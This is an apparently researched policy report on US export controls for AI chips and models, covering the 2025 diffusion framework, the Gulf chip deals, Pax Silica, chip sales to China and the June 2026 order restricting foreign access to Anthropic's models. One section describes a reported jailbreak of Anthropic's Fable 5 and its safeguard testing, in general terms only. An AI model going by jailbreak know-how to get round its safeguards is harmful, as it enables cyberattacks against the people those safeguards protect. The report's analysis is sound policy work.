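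| Importance to the chip industry | The inclusion of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The exclusion of Israel and the inclusion of New Zealand |
| Low risk of diversion | The exclusion of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | The exclusion of Switzerland and Portugal |

None of these criteria reproduces the list. The best guess is that officials combined political alignment with their own estimate of diversion risk, and perhaps made allowance for Taiwan because it manufactures most of the chips. Officials used their judgement to assign each country to a group, and the rule then used a formula to set how many chips the country could have.

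The law firm O'Melveny lists India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that faced caps. Some of these placements are easier to defend than others. The Biden administration's caution about Singapore looks reasonable. Singapore has an efficient customs service and close defence ties with the United States, but it is also a trading hub and the home of Megaspeed, the cloud company with tens of thousands of missing Nvidia chips. The Trump administration's November 2026 rule also treats Singapore as a diversion risk.

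The division of the European Union is much harder to defend. Goods move between member states without customs checks, so a German company could drive a server to Poland as easily as to Bavaria, but American law would have treated the trip to Poland as a re-export that needed a licence. If BIS feared that chips would leak through Poland, exempting Germany weakened the safeguard because chips could cross the open border, and without that fear there was no reason to cap Poland. The most likely explanation is that BIS had more confidence in some governments' enforcement than in others', but the regulatory text contains no comparison that a Polish official could check or act on.

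Of the three meanings of trust set out earlier, the rule was mainly about whether technology would leak. It assessed data-centre operators carefully, through inspections, staff vetting and records. It judged countries much more crudely, apparently in part by how closely each government's foreign policy matched Washington's. The rule largely left out how useful a country could be as a partner. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had the money and energy for huge data centres but got the same basic cap as countries that planned to build none.

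### Objections and replies

Morrison Foerster says that industry, along with American partners and allies, objected to the rule's effects. The Trump administration adopted many of their complaints when it abandoned the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged diplomatic relations.

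Chip makers stood to lose sales in dozens of countries at once. Defenders could point out that most customers, such as hospitals and American cloud companies, would never reach the limits, since small orders needed no licence and approved operators had large allowances. But an ambitious local firm in a country whose government had no arrangement with Washington would have had to compete with every other licensed buyer for 50,000 chips.

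In a comment to BIS that focused on models, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that worldwide use gives American developers data they need for research, so limiting the spread of models would weaken American leadership. The argument has some force against the control on weights, but developers collect usage data mainly from models they host themselves, and the rule did not restrict hosted access.

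A related worry was that countries facing caps would turn to China. China had few chips to spare in 2025, so the risk was greater for models than for hardware. The Trump administration also discouraged the use of Chinese chips on the day it dropped the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes how BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips without authorisation could break American export law, because Huawei had probably made them in violation of it.

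Chris MacKenzie defended the framework in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it "an important step forward" in thinking about global access to advanced technology. BIS defended it partly as predictable. In the Federal Register notice, BIS cited the legal requirement that export rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and it gave companies four months to study the rule before they had to comply. A company could look up the caps and plan around them, which is impossible when officials decide each case in private.

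Some limit by country was justified even though BIS already had detailed standards for operators, because an operator cannot guarantee everything itself. A data centre in Warsaw may have the same guards, staff checks and audits as one in Berlin, but each also depends on its local police, courts and customs officers. A hostile government could seize a data centre whatever its security rating. This doesn't justify giving Portugal the same limit as countries with far weaker institutions, however. A better rule would have published what BIS expected of a government and moved countries between groups as they met the standard.

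### Whether the rule was "rescinded" or "not enforced"

The rule's main duties never applied in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was abandoning the rule and would replace it. Accounts differ on whether this rescinded the rule. Nextgov reported that the Commerce Department "has rescinded" it, while Kirkland & Ellis wrote that the department had "initiated a rescission" and planned a formal notice later. Despite its title, Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the step as an instruction from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler to BIS staff not to enforce the rule.

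BIS issued an instruction that day in May 2025, but its press release could not repeal the framework, because removing a regulation normally takes another regulation. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) records in the official register show the rule as effective from 13 January 2025, with a later agenda entry entitled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The formal repeal came 18 months after the announcement, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and states that the framework "has never been enforced". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another alert from Wiley, also describes the November rule as formalising the decision BIS had announced in May 2025.

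| Date | Legal position |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The framework takes effect, but companies do not yet have to comply |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the framework and plans to rescind it |
| 15 May 2025 | The main compliance date passes without enforcement |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds most of the framework |

Morrison Foerster notes that during those 18 months it was unclear which parts of the framework were still valid, especially those that had written earlier BIS guidance into law. The November rule settled much of this. BIS deleted the control on model weights, although by then it had used its export powers in a different way to restrict a model that Anthropic was already running. It kept the exception for companies that make or store chips and the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

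In May 2025, BIS also issued guidance on particular transactions that served some of the framework's purpose. According to Kirkland & Ellis, BIS warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a foreign data centre would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies, and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also gave exporters 11 new warning signs of smuggling, including customers that gave a home address for delivery or had started buying advanced chips only after the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. The guidance asked exporters to judge each buyer, whereas the framework had also limited how much a whole country could receive.

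Once enforcement ended, buyers in India and Switzerland no longer faced a cap or a new licence requirement. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates benefited less, because rules from 2023 still required licences for advanced chips sent there. The Trump administration could therefore still bargain with each of them separately.

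## Choosing countries by negotiation: Gulf agreements, export packages and Pax Silica

After abandoning the framework, the Trump administration negotiated access with countries one at a time. A partner offers something Washington wants, such as investment, military help or a move away from Chinese suppliers, and officials decide how much access to give in return. These deals pass through several stages, from the leaders' announcement to a licence, a shipment and a working data centre. The figures usually shrink at each stage, so an announcement is poor evidence of what a partner has received.

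### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) began bargaining under President Biden. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 would run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president would join G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's ties to China, and the company agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The two companies gave both governments binding security assurances. Microsoft was responsible for much of the checking and could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

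Few chips followed at first. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. On BIS's performance scale, that is about 6,800 H100s, a seventh of the three-year cap the 2025 framework set for each middle-group country.

President Trump's visit in May 2025 led to much larger deals. The two governments agreed on a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and broke ground on a one-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build it with American partners. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

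In return, the White House said, the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those at home. It would also bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep the technology from leaking. Two months earlier, it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

Washington used licences to hold the UAE to these promises. Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department issued the first licences under the agreement only in the autumn, after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest as much in the United States as the chips were worth. G42 had to wait until November 2025, when the department authorised it to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, which are far more powerful than H100s. The approval came with security and reporting conditions.

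In July 2026 the United States relaxed its terms considerably. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes how BIS took the UAE off two lists of countries under tighter controls and added it to Country Group A:5, the list of favoured destinations. Chips received separate treatment. BIS created a list of named recipients and kept the licence requirement for everyone else, so the country's promotion did not free up chip exports by itself, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* points out. The list covers:

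- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies unless BIS names them separately;
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- eight companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries.

Press accounts made the change sound broader than it was. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that approved companies, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, could now get AI chips without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs, in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, objects that the rule widens the exceptions to licensing rather than abolishing it. That distinction makes little practical difference to an approved company, but the rule changed little for an Emirati bank that wants its own cluster of advanced chips.

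The expiry date gives Washington leverage over G42. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, wrote that G42 could buy the most advanced processors without limit but had nine months to become American. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, G42 and Core42 can apply again instead of moving their headquarters to the United States by the deadline. Moving the headquarters would give American authorities more power over the company's managers and records, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

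BIS justified the rule mainly by what the UAE had already done. According to Freifeld, the bureau cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the chips as a reward for that help. BIS also valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. That is close to the amount of the ten-year pledge, so it may include money promised but not yet spent.

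*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received for relaxing its controls. The criticism is fair as far as new commitments go. Rewarding the UAE for wartime help may encourage other countries to help in future, but it does not oblige the UAE to do anything more. The clearest new concession is that G42 may move its headquarters, but the company can avoid moving by reapplying.

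Mattone reported that other critics feared Chinese customers would rent computing power in the UAE. Core42's chief executive, whose company is among those that benefit, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. The critics had identified a real gap, because American rules still generally allowed such rentals in July. The November 2026 rule on remote computing narrowed this gap, though the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

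Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the campus's first two buildings were complete by early December 2026. Their 200 megawatts of capacity is a fifth of the one-gigawatt first stage and 4 percent of the whole plan. A GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the buildings could power about 100,000 of them. The chips covered by G42's November 2025 licence would fill about a third of that capacity. The buildings' completion does not show how many chips are installed, and future deliveries depend heavily on Nvidia. After the company's chief executive resigned in November, Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, warned that its turmoil could complicate both Emirati and Saudi plans.

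### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created HUMAIN, the kingdom's counterpart to G42, in May 2025. HUMAIN received the same authorisation as G42 in November 2025, on the day the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* announced $20 billion in commercial deals with the kingdom. However, the July 2026 rule covered only the UAE, so HUMAIN still needed licences for its chips.

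Qatar reached its agreement on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a ceiling of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order told federal agencies to use instead of "AI".) Up to 100,000 chips would go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Even if every chip were only as powerful as an H100, QAI alone could receive twice the 2025 framework's basic cap for a whole country.

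| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most that Washington has approved** | No fixed ceiling for listed recipients | Up to 35,000 GB300s for HUMAIN | Up to 300,000 chips, which Commerce has agreed to authorise |
| **What the partner offers** | Matching investment, safeguards against leaks, removal of Huawei equipment from G42 | Investment, security measures and reports | Investment, controls on physical and remote access, customer checks |
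| **Who checks** | BIS, and Microsoft for its own deal with G42 | BIS | BIS |
| **In place by early December 2026** | Two campus buildings (200 megawatts), plus chips in Microsoft's data centres | Unclear, since an authorisation does not show what HUMAIN bought | Too soon for deliveries |

The investment totals are the least reliable part of these agreements. The Commerce Department linked Qatar's chips to an economic partnership worth "at least $1.2 trillion", more than five times Qatar's annual GDP. A total that large must cover many years of trade and investment, some of which would have happened anyway. The chip ceilings are much easier to check, because exporters keep shipping records and BIS can count the machines.

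All three arrangements favour American operators to some degree. These operators were to receive four-fifths of the chips under the preliminary UAE agreement and can receive two-thirds under Qatar's. The November 2026 rule exempts many American-owned buyers from the new licence requirement in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The Trump administration has in effect kept one idea from the framework it abandoned, that chips in foreign countries are safer with American companies than with local ones.

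### The American AI Exports Program

Negotiating with each government takes a lot of officials' time. The American AI Exports Program gives companies more of the work. President Trump created it on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. The program's aim, as CyberScoop quotes the order, is for American "technologies, standards, and governance models" to be "adopted worldwide."

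The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a foreign customer needs to run AI. A package has five layers:

- hardware, such as chips, servers and cloud services;
- systems for collecting, moving and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security measures;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

A ministry could therefore buy a working service from one group of suppliers instead of assembling it from several. It would also depend on that group for every layer, and might find it hard to replace any one part.

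In the first round, between April and June 2026, the Commerce Department invited bids only from "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams with a ready-made offer. A consortium could have any number of members but needed an "anchor member" to lead it, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Designated packages join a catalogue that American diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. Their sellers get faster reviews of export applications, help from officials in negotiations and priority referrals for federal loans, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

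The programme selects sellers but leaves most of the choice of partner countries to other rules. An under secretary quoted by the International Trade Administration speaks of delivering AI to "trusted partners", but the executive order does not list eligible countries or set a test for eligibility. Under the order, bidders propose target markets, foreign customers decide whether to buy, and the ordinary export controls determine which sales need a licence. The programme becomes selective sharing only where a licence or an agreement with the host government adds continuing conditions.

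The US AI export program has so far produced applications and designations. Consortia submitted 78 bids, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). That was three times what officials had expected, and they worried about having enough staff for the growing work of commercial diplomacy, as IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The Commerce Department designated the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026. On 30 November, an "on-demand" round opened for companies that want support for a single deal and do not have a full stack to offer. A designation allows a package to appear in the catalogue but is not a sale, and three weeks from designation would be very little time to close a sale with a foreign government.

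Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce's package, for example, was among the 33, but the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. It is hard to see what the United States gains by promoting a sale that Salesforce could make alone. The programme could make more difference in a poorer country, where cheap federal finance might decide whether a ministry buys an American system or downloads a Chinese model to run on whatever hardware it can afford.

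### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition on AI supply chains, has many members but promises them less than a Gulf agreement does. It covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and models. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration in December 2025, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. Members say they want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, protect sensitive technology and invest together. The declaration is not a treaty, and no inspector checks whether members comply.

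The European Union and several European governments signed in late June 2026. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* points out that the White House was restricting their access to frontier models at the time. Anthropic's two newest models were then unavailable worldwide because of the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals. Signing did not restore the Europeans' access any sooner than anyone else's. In early July, after the department had lifted the order, the European Commission was still hoping to obtain Mythos by negotiating with Anthropic over Project Glasswing.

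Membership therefore gives countries no right to frontier models and little say in the controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape those controls "rather than having something that gets imposed."

Membership does not guarantee access to chips, either. On 16 November 2026 newspapers reported that Singapore and nine other members had signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The same day BIS filed its rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. One department was welcoming Singapore as a partner in protecting technology while another was restricting exports to it. These policies are compatible, since a country with a smuggling problem is a useful partner in stopping it, but a Singaporean official could reasonably question the partnership's value.

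*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories in San Francisco. They were the seven founders and the three countries that joined in early 2026, and did not include the European Union. The signatories agreed to treat the protection of critical technology as a shared endeavour, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). They planned five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

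The grouping has also produced a State Department programme, launched in August 2026, to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade would benefit members, particularly those that make chips or refine minerals. So far, though, Pax Silica has mostly produced declarations. Governments probably join because signing requires little of them and staying out might count against them when they later ask for something.

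### Licensed chip sales to China

For a few weeks in June 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy powerful American chips while a British hospital could not use Anthropic's newest models. This looks backwards if the United States was choosing its partners by how much it trusted them.

China did not have better access than allies overall. Allies could still buy better chips than any Washington would license for China, and the June order also kept the models from Chinese users. The same department had made separate decisions about chips and models, without a common principle.

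American policy on the chips has also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration halted sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and three months later it let them resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters story on the news site AsiaOne.

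Beijing then became the main obstacle, restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At roughly $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia stopped its shipments in November without saying whether the halt was permanent. American policy still allowed the sales in early December.

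Supporters argue that selling to China earns money for American chipmakers and keeps Chinese developers on American technology. Technopolis News reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." Supporters expect Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia to buy from Huawei instead, which will use the money to catch up. They also argue that American companies keep their lead because the H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips. The 25 percent tariff gives the government a share of the proceeds, perhaps $600 million on that quarter's sales.

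Opponents want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power so that the United States stays ahead. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, though it has more memory. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore provide nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and would raise China's total compute at that date by about 30 percent. Nobody could take the chips back after delivery, and Chinese companies could use them to train better open-weight models, which would give America's partners less reason to accept its conditions.

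Beijing's conduct has weakened the argument about dependence. If the Chinese government limits imports to avoid relying on American chips, selling them will do little to keep China reliant. Its conduct has also limited the harm, because few chips have arrived. The opponents have the better case on security, since the United States is offering a rival the resource it most lacks in return for modest revenue. But Beijing's restrictions suggest that it expects domestic chips to improve, and the complete American ban they want would give Chinese buyers even more reason to pay for that improvement.

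The United States asks the UAE to keep Chinese companies out of its data centres and asks G42 to remove Chinese equipment, yet it has been willing to sell chips directly to Alibaba. This is a problem for American diplomacy because partners may conclude that the restrictions are negotiable.

### Bargains compared with a published rule

Negotiators can announce a bargain quickly, but carrying it out has been slow. Qatar waited eighteen months between its economic partnership and its chip agreement. The exports programme took almost sixteen months to go from executive order to the first designated packages. The 2025 framework, by contrast, would have set terms for every country at once, and BIS promised some data-centre operators decisions within 30 days. A government can still act fast for a partner it wants to reward, as when BIS's rule for the UAE took effect the day it was filed. But officials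 can hold only so many negotiations, so countries that matter less to Washington are likely to wait longest.

Neither method has been predictable. A change of president ended the framework before its main duties applied. Under the bargains, Singapore became subject to a new licence requirement despite belonging to Pax Silica, and G42 does not know whether it can buy chips freely after April 2027. The November rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries to the licence list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower export status. Still, a country can work out its position from a published rule for as long as the rule lasts.

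Bargaining gives the United States more leverage. Under the framework, it could ask every government for a standard set of assurances, whereas negotiators could ask G42 to remove Huawei equipment and the UAE to pay for American data centres. Withholding licences in 2025 appears to have sped up the investment plans. But this leverage is greatest before the chips arrive, and partners have leverage too. The UAE had money, energy and military help to offer, and it obtained a status that Qatar and Saudi Arabia did not. If BIS renews G42's approval in April 2027 without asking for anything substantial, other partners will learn that they can wait out American conditions.

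Secret terms leave more room for favouritism. In September 2025 The New York Times examined the UAE chip agreement alongside an Abu Dhabi fund's $2 billion investment, made in a digital currency issued by a company that the Trump family partly owned. The same man chaired the fund and G42. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. Outsiders cannot tell whether the UAE was favoured, because no published standard sets how many chips a country with its record should have received. Companies face a similar difficulty, since eight American firms were on the UAE list from the start and any competitor has to ask BIS to be added.

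A published rule does not remove this risk, since BIS never explained how it chose the framework's 18 allies, but it makes unequal treatment easier to see. The Commerce Department describes Qatar's security requirements as similar to those in its earlier Gulf deals, which suggests officials already work from a common template. They could publish it and still negotiate investment and quantities separately. Other governments would then know the minimum they had to meet, and Congress could ask why a partner got better terms.

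## Restricting who may use a running model: the June 2026 order and the allies' response

A government can cut off a hosted model much faster than it can stop a shipment of chips. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off every foreign national's access to two Anthropic models: Fable 5, the company's new public model, and Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system behind it. The order applied even to citizens of America's closest allies, and allied governments began asking for exceptions within days. In September a narrower dispute began over whether British government testers could examine new American models before release.

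### The order day by day

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because it was an is-informed letter, it took effect immediately. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* describes Bloomberg's report that the letter also threatened prosecution. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running.

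| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter | None, once Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter, and G7 delegates discuss an exemption with American officials | None |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask for the legal basis and the evidence | None |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government | None |
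| 26 June | A second letter exempts listed organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 | The listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnects them |
| 30 June | The department ends the requirement for both models | The listed organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | The public for Fable 5, selected organisations for Mythos 5 |

The 26 June letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). An annex named these partners, which Anthropic described as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government could not. Lutnick kept the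 right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios (2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*), which also reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concern.

Four days later the department dropped the licence requirement altogether. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, address them, and cooperate with the government. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had been working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune.

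### What set it off

A warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, reportedly triggered the order. An Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. The government has not confirmed Amazon's role. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly mentioned only a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, according to Rozenshtein.

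Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny the story when a House committee asked him in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said such work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Sacks said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, however, said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a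 jailbreak.

Because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, a filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many defenders. Before launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and relied on monitoring to catch whoever used it.

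Anthropic's strongest argument is its comparison with GPT-5.5. If another generally available model could find the same flaws, removing Fable would have protected very little. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But outsiders cannot check whether the demonstration Anthropic saw was the one that alarmed officials, and the company said only that it believed so.

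Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. President Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke", according to The National. This made the government's technical case harder for allies to accept without question, though it doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith.

A rule based on nationality was also a poor way to address a jailbreak, because the technique would work just as well for an American criminal and the order left Anthropic free to serve Americans. The most likely reason for choosing such a rule is that export law let the department restrict foreign users quickly but gave it no equivalent power over a domestic product launch.

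### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

The letter cited two powers. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. To use either power in this way, the department had to treat the model as something the regulations cover and a foreigner's use of it as an export.

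The regulations cover "technology", which they define as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify that item. Treating the model itself as controlled technology was new, since the 2025 framework had controlled model weights, a file that somebody could copy and send abroad.

Treating remote use as an export was also new. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no source code or underlying technology. The opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it reveals nothing.

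The government's best reply is probably distillation. If a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, then access does transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for a model if it doesn't for a program.

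Rozenshtein also suggests that particular answers might be controlled technology if they contain what somebody needs to build or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This argument is more plausible, because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and the order also stopped a Canadian from asking Fable to summarise a contract. A complete ban would make sense on this theory only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the parties disagreed about whether they could.

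Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using the power against every foreign person regardless of country. The department could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer might sign up under a Canadian identity, but that risk is a better reason to check identities carefully than to cut off the Canadian government.

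In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress (2026) also asked whether the department had followed the steps that the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not go through the same process as licences. His explanation fits section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not obviously cover the power over emerging technology, which has its own procedure.

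The members of Congress also asked in their letter what criteria the department would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether it had tested other models to the same standard. They wanted answers by 26 June. On that day the department sent Anthropic its list of exempt organisations.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill already before Congress, would have settled part of the argument by bringing remote use under export controls. It had passed the House 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, but was still in a Senate committee in August. Mayer Brown takes the bill's existence as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That is reasonable evidence but not proof, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to explain why a hosted model is an item it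 can control.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that had built its platform on Fable 5, challenged the order in a lawsuit filed in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion has employees in Canada, so the order would have cut off some of its staff even if Anthropic could have applied it only to the people it covered. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion mainly argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute. It also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some controls.

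The outcome of the suit is unclear. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, which gave the company what it most needed without a judgment. American courts usually dismiss a case when nothing is left to decide, though a plaintiff can sometimes continue by showing that the government could easily do the same thing again. Legion would have had some evidence of this because, according to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that BIS could also restrict other models if their developers ignored the president's voluntary testing process.

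The order probably went beyond the department's powers, at least as applied to ordinary customers. The legal case for applying it to foreign employees who handled the weights was much stronger, but Rozenshtein notes that doing so could have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from working on the problem that worried the government.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

Providers routinely block whole countries using customers' internet addresses, payment cards and billing details. These show roughly where somebody is, but the order depended on citizenship and residence status. It applied to a Canadian student in Texas, but not to an American on holiday in Toronto or a Canadian with permanent residence in the United States. Nothing in an ordinary account would distinguish the student from the permanent resident.

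Business customers made the task harder. A company may hold one account for thousands of employees whose names the provider may not know. Other companies build the model into their own products, so the people using it are those companies' customers. Anthropic would have needed every such company to check its own users and vouch for the result. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for this purpose.

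Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Checking the documents of 100 million of them, at two minutes each, would take 3.3 million hours, or more than 1,600 people working for a year. Software could do most of this far more quickly, but a system that made one mistake in every thousand checks would still misclassify 100,000 people. Giving access to a foreigner by mistake could have counted as an unlicensed export, with criminal penalties possible.

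Reddie suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic by making American customers feel the effects of the order. That is possible, but the company had no notice and faced a threat of prosecution, so turning everything off was the safest way to comply. With a few weeks' notice, it could probably have kept some verified American organisations connected.

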